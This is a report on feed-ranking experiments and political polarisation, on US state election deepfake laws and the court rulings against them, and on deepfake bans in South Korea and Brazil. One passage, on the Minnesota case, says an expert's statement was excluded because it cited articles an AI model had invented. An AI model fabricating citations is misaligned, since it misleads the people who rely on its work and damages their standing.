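The 1,256 participants, two-thirds of them Democrats, took part for ten days in the summer of 2024. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added more of them, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

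| | Participants | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts pushed down | 727 | 91% fewer | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Hostile posts added | 529 | 23% more | 2.5 degrees colder |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party normally take about three years to cool by this much. Each estimate is uncertain on its own, and the true warming could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two experiments used separate groups of people and moved them in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if neither effect were real. About three-quarters of participants did not notice any change in their feed, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

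The effect on mood did not last. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but there was no difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment. The researchers asked about feelings toward the other party only once afterward, the day after the experiment ended, so the extra warmth may have faded too.

### Why the results differ

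One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain describes the Piccardi experiment as a direct challenge to the Meta study. The two are compatible if the hostility of posts is what matters and a chronological feed changes it only a little. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil language but increased political content, and these changes may have offset each other.

The researchers also measured different outcomes. People's loyalty to a party and dislike of its rival are long-held and stable, and neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues changed them. Opinions about that summer's news are easier to change. A Republican with no firm view of Zelensky in July could form one by September without liking Democrats any less.

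The platform and year also matter. In 2020 Facebook was running emergency measures against election falsehoods, while in 2023 X showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists. Musk had bought X less than a year before the experiment, and he endorsed Trump about a year after it. Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

Longer experiments did not produce bigger effects. The largest change in feelings towards the other party came from the shortest experiment, and three months on a chronological feed had no measurable effect. In another experiment, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings on three platforms for six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. The two-degree change Piccardi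 found would be about 0.1 standard deviations, assuming that answers have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, as they often do on such scales.

A small experiment can only detect a large effect, so small experiments that report one may be overstating it. A referee raised this problem when reviewing the plan for Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a study that could detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations or more. The referee wrote that feeds typically had much smaller effects on attitudes, and that one of the larger effects on record, 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, came from a study of 17,635 people.

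All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while millions of others kept their usual feeds. Politicians still wrote posts to rank well, and participants on a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found in ranked feeds and reposted. Milli and colleagues note that if ranking leads people to write angrier posts, the chronological feed gets angrier too, so comparing the two feeds understates the harm.

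The only way to see the effect of removing ranking from a whole network is to simulate it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a platform on which everybody has a chronological feed. The simulated users reposted less on average, though more in about a third of the months, and spread their reposts more evenly among the accounts they followed. The simulation covers reposts, not opinions, so it doesn't show whether a whole country's politics would change.

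### What the experiments mean for votes

None of these experiments measured whether anyone's vote changed. Milli's audit and the X experiment took place in 2023, when there was no presidential election, and Piccardi's ended more than two months before one. The closest evidence comes from a study in which people gave up Facebook altogether before the 2020 election and then reported how they had voted. Net votes for Trump were lower in that group, but the difference fell short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

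Party identification did not change in the experiment on X, which suggests that few people would have switched parties. Even a few might be enough to change the result of a close election. If a fifth of voters use X's ranked feed and it moves one in a hundred of them to the other party, the margin shifts by 0.4 points. Reliably detecting a one-point change in vote choice would require about 39,000 people in each group, but Gauthier and colleagues had about 600 per group when they turned the ranking on.

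Both companies have since changed their ranking. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the system that X published in January 2026. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that people saw less news on Facebook. But *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) covers political posts of every kind, including those by friends and by pages that are not about politics. It estimates that three updates changed the number of political posts people saw by less than 1 per cent, although at least one of the updates explicitly cut political and civic news.

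### Re-ranking as a remedy

The Piccardi experiment suggests that a platform could calm its users a little without deleting any posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they chose not to remove posts because of concerns about censorship. A participant who kept scrolling would eventually reach the hostile posts.

In practice few people scroll that far. Participants saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts, so for most readers the filter came close to removing them. Before the experiment changed anything, a third of the political posts that participants saw met the definition of hostile, so any platform that adopted this filter would hide a large part of its political argument.

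Someone also has to define what the filter looks for. The eight things the model looked for included support for undemocratic candidates and biased evaluation of politicised facts. Americans disagree about which candidates are undemocratic. In Romania, the people running such a filter would have had to decide during the campaign whether Georgescu was undemocratic. Angry posts can also be true and important, for example when they report that a candidate has taken bribes.

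No feed ranking is neutral. A chronological feed favours people who post all day, and on Facebook it showed people more untrustworthy content. X's ranking already favoured conservative activists over newspapers, whether or not anybody intended this. Someone has to choose the criteria, and a platform's owner is at least as likely as a researcher to have political interests. Giving the decision to a government would be worse, because the party in power could define hostility to itself as undemocratic.

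Re-ranking by hostility would also do little about deepfakes. The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly was calm and professional, so its tone would not have pushed it down a feed. Facebook's emergency measures were more relevant to deepfakes because they targeted unreliable sources. However, they relied on ratings of news outlets, and the Slovak recording spread from politicians' personal accounts.

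Brady's team tried a ranking that relies less on judging opinions. It pushed toxic posts down and reduced the reach of people who post constantly, whatever their politics. Users saw less outrage than on the engagement-ranked feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. A limit on constant posters would not have stopped the Romanian campaign, whose tens of thousands of accounts each posted only about a hundred comments. Another approach, which X uses to select user-written corrections, rewards agreement between people who normally disagree.

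Users could also choose what their feeds show. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the tweets each person said they wanted, and it was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. This was mainly because it left out the other side's tweets, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem.

Bluesky users can already choose feeds that outsiders have built. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers, and Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes plans for a range of feeds designed to reduce hostility. Letting people choose their feeds avoids the censorship problem, because nobody imposes a ranking on anyone else. But feeds designed to reduce hostility would probably reach mostly people who are already bothered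 by hostile posts. In the X experiment, three-quarters of the participants were using the default feed, although the alternative was one tap away.

Companies may worry that changing that default would reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss, but people reposted 0.46 per cent of posts in the group with fewer hostile posts and 0.74 per cent in its control group, and likes were lower too. The study had 727 participants, so a real loss of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Facebook's chronological feed did greatly reduce the time users spent on the platform. Some Facebook employees have said that Meta ended its emergency measures after the 2020 election because it wanted to grow. By March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was rising again.

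## American state deepfake laws in court

Congress has passed no law specifically about AI in political ads, so what an American campaign may do with a deepfake depends mostly on the state. The states haven't reached a consensus, according to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. Older federal laws still apply. For example, the FCC fined Steve Kramer for the fake Biden calls under a law against falsifying caller ID.

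In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, writes in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) that 28 of them require a disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even if they carry an AI warning.

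The count of three bans includes only laws under which no label can make a deepfake legal. Other sources would count more, because many disclosure laws ban deepfakes unless they carry a disclaimer. The Washington Times (2026), for example, described Hawaii's law as a ban, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, treated it as a labelling rule.

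In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint over AI ads that showed her in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". She argued that the state's 30-day ban should be counted back from the start of early voting, not from election day (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*). Her opponent's campaign removed the ads and called them obvious parody.

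### The Harris parody and California's two laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris. An AI copy of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that anyone who criticised her was both sexist and racist. Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote on X that this kind of video should be illegal. On 17 September he signed two bills, and Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

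The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed deceptive election material from 120 days before an election to 60 days after. It covered digitally made or altered audio and video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. There also had to be a reasonable likelihood that the material would damage a candidate's good name or chances of winning, or would give people false grounds to doubt the result. Anyone who received it could sue for damages. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in large type.

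AB 2655 required large online platforms to give users a way to report deceptive election posts, to respond to each report within 36 hours, and to remove or label posts the law covered. Candidates and elected officials could sue a platform that failed to comply.

### Why AB 2839 failed on free speech

Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as quoted in WORLD's *California ruling protects deepfake satire*. His final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), is dated 29 August. By then the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political humour, had joined the case.

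The ruling applies strict scrutiny, the test American judges use for most laws that restrict speech because of its subject. Judge Mendez first asks whether the First Amendment, the constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects the speech. It protects many lies, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. Fraud and defamation are long-standing exceptions to that protection, and California argued that AB 2839 resembled them. Mendez disagreed. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie or suffered an injury, and only the person harmed by a defamatory statement can sue over it. AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely and let almost anyone sue.

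The judge then asks whether the law treats speech differently according to its content. AB 2839 did, since it covered only candidates, officials and elections. It also treated speech differently according to viewpoint, because it banned deepfakes that made a candidate look worse but not ones that made the candidate look better. And it favoured some speakers, for example by letting candidates publish deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer.

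If a law restricts speech based on its content, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Mendez accepted the first point and mentioned the fake Biden calls as an example of the danger. The state can't meet the second requirement just by showing that its own method is easier.

California lost on this point because Mendez found no substantial evidence that the alternatives to its law would fail. He pointed out that people could already sue for defamation, copyright infringement or invasion of privacy. The state could also have paid for public education about AI or relied on fact-checkers. It could have written a narrower law against false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates actually harmed by a fake to sue.

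Mendez ruled against the law despite its exemption for satire, which required a disclaimer. The disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos, and he wrote that a compulsory label on a parody "would kill the joke". California asked him to strike down only the rule on type size. He refused because the remaining label requirement would have applied to satire and to candidates' videos of themselves, but not to fakes intended to deceive.

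Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's base and put off everyone else, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered Kohls's video, the lawyer took no position, although California had argued earlier in the case that a voter could have believed it was real. This weakened the state's defense, since people can hardly be expected to obey a law when the state can't say whether it covers the best-known example.

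### Why AB 2655 failed on Section 230

Section 230, a federal law of 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. X and the video site Rumble argued that AB 2655 treated websites this way, and Mendez agreed at a hearing on 5 August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) two weeks later.

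Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), written by lawyers for Rumble and the satirists, describes his reasoning. He reasoned that deciding whether to take down a post is what publishers do, and that adding a label is similar to editing because it changes how the post appears. In his view, the duty to accept reports existed only to serve the other two duties. He also reasoned that Congress wanted platforms to moderate themselves without the threat of lawsuits, and that federal law overrides a conflicting state law.

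Section 230 could not have helped Kohls against AB 2839, because it protects only against liability for material that somebody else provides, and he made the video himself. In the platforms' case, Mendez ruled on Section 230 and so did not need to decide their free speech claims. This second ruling is easier to undo because Congress could amend Section 230 with an ordinary vote, though a revived AB 2655 would then have to survive the First Amendment.

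Rumble said its users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day and human reviewers enforce the site's rules. Under the law, it said, at least 866 people would count as candidates in California in 2026, and the undefined term "elected official" could cover hundreds of thousands more across the country. Reviewers would have to find out whether the person in a clip had really said the words. The law required action only on reported posts, so the burden would have been lighter than the 12,000 hours suggest. But a platform could be sued for leaving up too much and faced no penalty for removing too much, so it would have had good reason to delete whatever people reported.

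California appealed on 19 September 2025. It argues that the law does not necessarily treat a platform as a publisher, because it might also cover large platforms that do not moderate posts. The challengers reply that the state has not named any such platform, and that X and Rumble do moderate posts. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the appeal court appears not to have ruled by early December.

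Nobody has to comply with AB 2655 while the appeal is pending. The judgment protects only X and Rumble, but in the *Joint Stipulation Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) California agreed not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers. The agreement ends if the appeal court sets the judgment aside. The appeal briefs address only AB 2655, so the ruling on AB 2839 appears to stand.

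### Montana's rule for negative ads

Montana's law was milder than California's. Passed in 2025, it required a disclaimer on certain AI-generated political ads in the 60 days before an election or the start of voting, according to the lawyers who challenged it. It covered ads that depict a candidate or party and are meant to "injure the reputation" of that candidate or party or otherwise deceive voters, as quoted in MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

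Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government, sent mailers with AI pictures of state legislators. Some legislators were shown holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to represent bills they had supported. Another, who had backed a higher fuel tax, was shown pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Candidates and their allies complained to the state that the mailers were illegal, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The institute, which also represents Kohls, took Bartel's case against Knudsen, Montana's attorney general.

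On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violates the First Amendment and barred Montana from enforcing it against Bartel and the committee. The law's most obvious weakness is that its wording treats flattering and damaging deepfakes differently. A committee that published a fake AI picture of a legislator rescuing a child from a flood would need no disclaimer unless it meant to deceive voters. A committee that published a fake picture of the same legislator pumping out banknotes could face civil penalties or prosecution for leaving the disclaimer off. American courts are especially hostile to rules that burden one side of a political argument, and incumbents, who write election laws, benefit most from a burden on criticism.

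The legislators probably wrote "injure the reputation" to make the law resemble defamation, which also covers only harmful statements. But defamation also requires a false statement of fact, and nobody could have mistaken the petrol pump image for a photograph of a real event.

Chris Gallus, the state official who handles such complaints, seems to have agreed. He said he planned to dismiss the ones against Bartel because the mailers were satire, not deepfakes, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that Watters still thought Bartel had reason to fear enforcement, given the complaints during the primary and how Gallus had handled them. If a committee has to wait for an official to clear its mailers, the decision may come after the election.

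Watters's order protects only the people who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot block a policy for everyone, only for the plaintiffs before them. Mendez's order on AB 2839, issued two months later, has the same limit. So in the last seven weeks of the 2026 campaign, Bartel could send out his mailers without a disclaimer, while another Montana committee with the same pictures still had to add one or go to court. In practice Watters's order probably protects more people than it names, since any new plaintiff could cite it and the state would expect to lose, but a volunteer with a Facebook page is unlikely to know that.

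### Hawaii, New Mexico and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election ads without a disclaimer, even if the distributor did not intend to deceive anyone. It covered ads that risked harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters", which is the usual purpose of political ads. The Babylon Bee sued, and in January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down because it discriminated by content and speaker (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) called the ruling an important victory for satirical commentary.

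The Babylon Bee has since challenged a New Mexico law that requires deceptive ads to carry a disclaimer worded by the state. In August 2026, it asked a judge to block the law (*Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). If it wins there too, many of the 28 disclosure laws could be open to the same challenge.

Kohls has done less well in Minnesota. In September 2024 he and Mary Franson, a state representative, challenged the state's outright ban. A federal judge refused to block it in January 2025, without deciding whether it is constitutional. She held that Kohls was not at risk under the law, because it covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe and his were labelled as parody. She also held that Franson had waited too long after the law took effect to claim an emergency. The judge excluded an expert's statement supporting the ban because it cited articles that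 an AI model had invented.

Mendez reached the opposite conclusion about the same man's work, finding that ordinary people had mistaken the California plaintiffs' satirical videos for real ones, so a law against realistic fakes covered them. The Minnesota reasoning would let more bans survive, because satirists, the most sympathetic plaintiffs, could not challenge them. It would also give satirists some protection, since a state that wins by arguing that its law does not cover parody will find it hard to prosecute a parody later.

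### A disclosure rule and a ban under strict scrutiny

Langehennig compares two of the newest laws, which show how the test applies to different kinds of rules. No court appears to have ruled on either.

| | Louisiana, June 2026 | Maryland, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Campaign ads that use AI to depict a state or local candidate falsely | Realistic images, audio or video that depict a person falsely |
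| Does a warning make the fake legal? | Yes | No |
| What leads to a criminal penalty | Leaving out the warning, and damaging the candidate's reputation or deceiving voters | Knowing or reckless use, intent such as influencing a vote, and actual or intended harm to a voter or petition |
| Maximum penalty | $2,000 and two years in prison | $5,000 and five years in prison |

Louisiana's rule is content-based because it applies only to ads about candidates. The state would ask for a milder test than strict scrutiny, since the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political ads in *Citizens United* (2010) without requiring them to be the least restrictive option. Mendez rejected that argument as applied to satire, and courts in his federal circuit apply strict scrutiny to most compelled disclosures. Louisiana is in a different circuit, so judges there could choose the milder test.

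Under strict scrutiny, the state's interest in telling voters that a scene is fake would probably count as compelling. A label is also less restrictive than removal, because the ad stays up. Louisiana's rule seems to cover flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, which avoids Montana's problem. Its exclusion of candidates for federal office is a weakness, because a voter could see a labelled fake of a mayor and an unlabelled fake of a senator. A court may excuse this, because federal law governs much of how federal campaigns are regulated. The size of the warning could matter more. An appeal court once rejected a health warning that would have covered 20 per cent of an advertisement. A rule requiring a short line of text on a paid ad would have a fair chance of surviving, but a judge might still refuse to apply it to a comedian.

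Maryland's case is harder because it must explain why a label would not be enough. It could argue that people crop labels off, as happened when Musk reposted the Kohls video, or that many viewers never read them, but the state must prove this.

Maryland's law requires more than a likelihood of harm, which helps the state's defence. A prosecutor has to show that the person knew the material was false or was reckless about it, and that a voter suffered harm or was meant to. These requirements bring it much closer to a fraud law than AB 2839 was. But the law does not define harm. If harm means losing the chance to vote, as when a fake official announces the wrong date, the ban would resemble the narrower law that Mendez recommended and would probably survive. If harm means choosing a candidate because of a false impression, the ban would cover much the same material as California's. Langehennig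 notes that misleading voters about a candidate is not automatically a violation, which suggests the first reading but leaves the law unclear for people who could face five years in prison.

### The states' arguments and the replies

States argue first that a forged recording cheats voters of an informed choice. Courts largely accept this, but the evidence in the California case was weak on both sides. Christopher Lucas, who helped run the Elizabeth Warren experiment, testified for the challengers that fears about deepfakes were speculative. California's own expert conceded that research on their effects was limited. In Lucas's experiment, the deepfake was no more believable than text or audio. A state could fairly reply that a deepfake can do harm even if older kinds of lie work just as well, but it would then have to explain why it punishes only the digital kind.

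The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* also compares a deepfake to forcing a person to say or do something on video. This seems to describe what was wrong with the fake Talarico better than voter deception does, since many viewers knew he was not real. But it supports a right to sue only for the person whose face and voice were used, not for every viewer. A privacy group that backed AB 2839 in court conceded that the law went further than existing rules on impersonation and likeness.

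The disagreement over existing remedies is more evenly balanced. Fraud and defamation law show that free speech does not protect every lie, and a candidate falsely shown taking a bribe can sue. But a lawsuit usually takes longer than a campaign, and a politician has to prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Legal threats don't always help. When lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Wisconsin Democrat, demanded that her opponent stop posting AI videos of her, he replied with an AI duck yelling "cease and desist", Walker reported. Defamation law doesn't cover a fake notice that polling has moved to Wednesday, because the notice damages nobody's reputation. Other laws may cover it, as the Voting Rights Act covered Kramer's calls.

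States have a better argument that deepfakes spread too fast for the usual American remedy of answering false statements with true ones. California's expert said this, but Mendez preferred the evidence of John Ayers, an expert for the challengers, who said that user-written corrections and the chatbot Grok already work on a large scale. X runs both and was suing over AB 2655. In Slovakia, the first correction came within hours but still seems to have missed much of the audience. Fact-checkers can't promise to reach the people who saw a fake, so Mendez was probably too confident that more speech would be enough.

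But his ruling did not depend on that. Under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that milder measures would fail, and nobody has good data on how many voters are misled by a deepfake released late in a campaign or how many a correction reaches. Because the state loses whenever the evidence is missing, most deepfake laws will fail the test for now. Defenders of the test would say it should work this way, because a government that could restrict political speech on a plausible guess would restrict a lot of it.

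The most fundamental objection is about who decides what is true. Under AB 2655, candidates and officials could sue a platform over posts that criticised them. In Montana, a state official had to decide in an election year whether a picture of a legislator with a pride flag was satire. Courts routinely judge truth in defamation cases, but usually after the statement has been made and they have heard evidence. Adam Schulman, Bartel's lawyer, argued that candidates can rebut what opponents publish about them and that elections have always been rough.

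A law limited to false information about voting would avoid most of these difficulties, because an election date is a matter of fact and an official who states it favours no side. Such a law would have covered the fake Irish bulletin's claim that the vote had been called off, but not the Slovak recording or the Talarico ads. Part of Maryland's new law is of this kind. It requires the state's top election official to publicly correct false information about voting when there are credible reports of it, and lets the official ask a court to order its removal. The order cannot be directed at an online service that hosts other people's posts, so the official would still have to find whoever posted the fake. Nobody ever found the person who made the Slovak recording.

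## Bans on election deepfakes in South Korea and Brazil

South Korea and Brazil both ban deepfakes from election campaigns, even when they are labeled and the person shown has consented. In the United States, the First Amendment would almost certainly rule out bans this broad. South Korea's parliament passed its ban as a criminal law. The judges of Brazil's electoral court wrote that country's ban and also decide who has broken it.

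### South Korea's 90-day ban

The South Korean ban passed in December 2023 with support from both main parties and took effect on 29 January 2024, ten weeks before a general election. The country had seen few harmful deepfakes of its own. The main domestic example in The Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th* was "AI Yoon", a digital double that Yoon Suk Yeol's own campaign used in 2022 to make him seem friendlier. The article's harmful examples, including the Slovak recording, came from abroad.

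Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act bans making, editing, sharing, screening or posting AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning from 90 days before a vote until polling day if the material is "difficult to distinguish from reality". The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $7,000 to $34,000). Open Net Korea, a group that campaigns for free speech online, points out in *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) that the ban applies even to true content. Under this law, the Californian candidate who lost his voice and openly campaigned with a clone of it would have been committing a crime.

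Outside the 90 days, a campaign deepfake is legal if it carries a label. A lawmaker quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* said that false content would still be punishable if labeled, and would be punished more harshly if not. The drafters had looked at the time limits in California and Texas, which are based on the idea that victims of fakes released close to an election have little time to respond.

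The National Election Commission, an independent body that runs South Korea's elections, enforces the ban. Its staff search social media and check suspicious posts by eye and ear, then with detection software, and in hard cases with outside experts. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the government added a detection model, developed with the interior ministry, for the local elections of June 2026. When officials find a violation, they ask the platform to delete it, and the platform must do so without delay.

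### What ten thousand deletion requests show

South Korea's election commission acted on fewer than 400 deepfake posts around the 2024 general election and requested 10,510 deletions around the presidential election of June 2025. By 27 May 2026, a week before the local elections, it had requested another 10,319 deletions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

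The three periods differed in length. The 2025 vote was a snap election held after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from the presidency on 4 April, so the ban could have applied for only about 61 days.

| Election | Requests | Days covered | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, April 2024 | under 400 | 73 | about 5 |
| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 | 61 | 172 |
| Local, June 2026 (to 27 May) | 10,319 | 84 | 123 |

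The commission made fewer requests per day in 2026 than in 2025, even though thousands of candidates were running in local elections rather than a handful for president. The last week of a campaign is usually the busiest, but the commission would have had to make about 5,400 requests that week, six times its earlier pace, to match the 2025 rate.

Requests can rise even when the number of fakes falls. Suppose forgers post 20,000 fakes before one election and officials find a quarter of them, which leads to 5,000 requests. If forgers post 10,000 before the next election and officials find 80 per cent, requests rise to 8,000. Better searching alone probably doesn't explain the jump after 2024, because the jump is so large and image generators also improved a great deal that year. But the commission's totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

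Mistakes may also inflate the count. A tool with the Canadian detector's error rate would wrongly flag about 7,600 of every million real images. The totals don't show how many people saw a post before it was removed.

Criminal cases have been much rarer than deletions. During the 2025 campaign the commission filed its first complaint under the ban, partly over 35 forum posts with images of candidates in prison uniform and ten YouTube videos with AI newsreaders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. Police had not indicted anyone when Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election* appeared during that campaign. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reports that two people in a small city were fined 5 million won each that December.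 This is below the ban's minimum fine, so they had presumably broken the labelling rule.

A bigger case followed the 2026 vote. On 9 June police searched the South Gyeongsang provincial government's headquarters over allegations that the campaign of the governor-elect, Park Wan-su, had made deepfake videos and misused government resources, according to Herald Business' *Police raid South Gyeongnam governor-elect's camp over deepfake, election interference allegations* (2026). South Korean politicians lose office if a court fines them 1 million won or more for an election offence. The minimum fine for a banned deepfake is 10 million won, so any winner personally convicted under the ban would lose office.

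### Whether the South Korean ban goes too far

Open Net Korea asked the Constitutional Court on 1 October 2025 to strike down the ban, and the court appears not to have ruled yet. The group mainly argues that the ban punishes the use of a technique whether or not it causes harm. The ban could cover a reconstruction of a proven event that nobody filmed, a parody of a corrupt candidate, or an invented face used by someone who fears reprisals for campaigning openly. Fakes that deceive voters were already illegal, because the election law has long made it a crime to spread false facts about a candidate.

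The ban's simplicity is also the best argument for it. Officials only have to decide whether the material is AI-made, realistic and meant for campaigning. They don't have to predict whether a fake will harm a candidate, as California's AB 2839 requires, or decide whether a joke is fair. Flattering fakes are as illegal as hostile ones. This leaves less room for political favouritism, but it also bans a lot of harmless material.

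South Koreans are also used to tight campaign rules. Candidates for local office get an official campaign of only 13 days, so a 90-day ban on one kind of material is a smaller departure than in Texas. But the Constitutional Court has been loosening these rules. In a 2023 decision that Open Net Korea quotes, it wrote that for political expression "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception". That principle is hard to reconcile with a ban that applies whether or not the material is true, labelled or made with consent.

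The enforcers' credibility matters as well, because voters have to trust the election commission to say which videos are fake. The prime minister, Kim Min-seok, said in April 2026 that campaign deepfakes were illegal with or without a label and promised the strictest punishment for AI fake news (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). His party was competing in the elections seven weeks later. The commission is independent of the government, but it damaged its reputation by running short of ballot papers on polling day (Yi, *Why Korea's election watchdog became untouchable*, 2026). In November a special counsel accused eight election officials of entering false turnout figures or tampering with count records, and a court ordered the arrest of one of them (The Korea Times, *1 election official arrested in alleged vote count manipulation case*, 2026). Investigators said the commission later corrected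 the final tallies.

Courts can review the commission's deletion requests, but slowly. In April 2020, two days before a general election, the commission's Daejeon branch told the operator of a women's online forum to delete posts under a rule unrelated to AI. The operator sued and lost in the appeal court. In December 2025, more than five years after the election, the Supreme Court of Korea overturned that judgment and sent the case back (*2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소*, 2025).

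### Brazil's rules and the 2026 changes

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court organises elections and settles disputes about them. Under a 1997 law, it also issues detailed campaign rules by 5 March of each election year. Its seven judges serve two-year terms.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral) adopted its main AI rules in February 2024. AI material in campaign advertising generally needs a clear, prominent notice that says it is AI and names the technology. Deepfakes are illegal even with the notice. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a real or fictitious person in order to favour or harm a candidacy. The court quoted it in a decision against a candidate who had faked endorsements by foreign public figures (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2026). The ban applies even if the person shown consented (Correio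 Braziliense, 2026).

The heaviest penalty is losing the candidacy or the office won. Alexandre de Moraes, then head of the court, stressed this before the 2024 municipal elections, according to Reuters' *Brazil Justice Moraes warns political candidates not to use AI against opponents*.

On 2 March the court unanimously passed *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which tightened the rules for the October 2026 general election. The resolution banned publishing new AI content with the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The ban covers the same final days as Slovakia's silence period but works better for the victim of a fake, because a candidate can still post an ordinary video denying it.

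The resolution also made platforms share legal liability if they did not immediately remove unlabelled or banned AI content during the election period. Once a platform knew of an order against a post, it had to remove copies of the post without another order. Chatbot companies could not let their products recommend or rank candidates, even if a user asked.

Another change could help politicians who call real recordings fake. If the person complaining would find it too hard to prove digital manipulation, the judge may require the other side to prove that the material is lawful and its information true. This makes sense when a campaign has the original files and the victim does not. But a journalist with a leaked tape of unknown origin might be unable to prove that it is genuine, and the politician on the tape would only have to persuade a judge that manipulation was too hard to prove.

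### An AI football match

On 13 June 2026 Lindbergh Farias, a congressman from President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's party, posted an AI video on Instagram in which Lula's team beat its political opponents at football. The players included Farias, Lula and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, who was about to run against Lula and is a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The caption called the Bolsonaros a family of gangsters and linked their side to militias.

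Flávio Bolsonaro's Liberal Party complained to the electoral court that the video was illegal early campaigning with unlabelled AI. It wanted the video removed, reposts banned, other platforms warned and copies blocked automatically by hash, a digital fingerprint that software uses to recognise copies of a file. The video had about 30,600 views by then.

Judge André Mendonça granted part of this in an interim order. He gave Farias and Instagram 24 hours to remove the post and barred Farias from reposting it without a clear AI notice, under threat of daily fines. He refused the general warnings, and he refused the automatic blocking because it could also block news reports and criticism. The full court unanimously endorsed the order on 14 August in its *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026).

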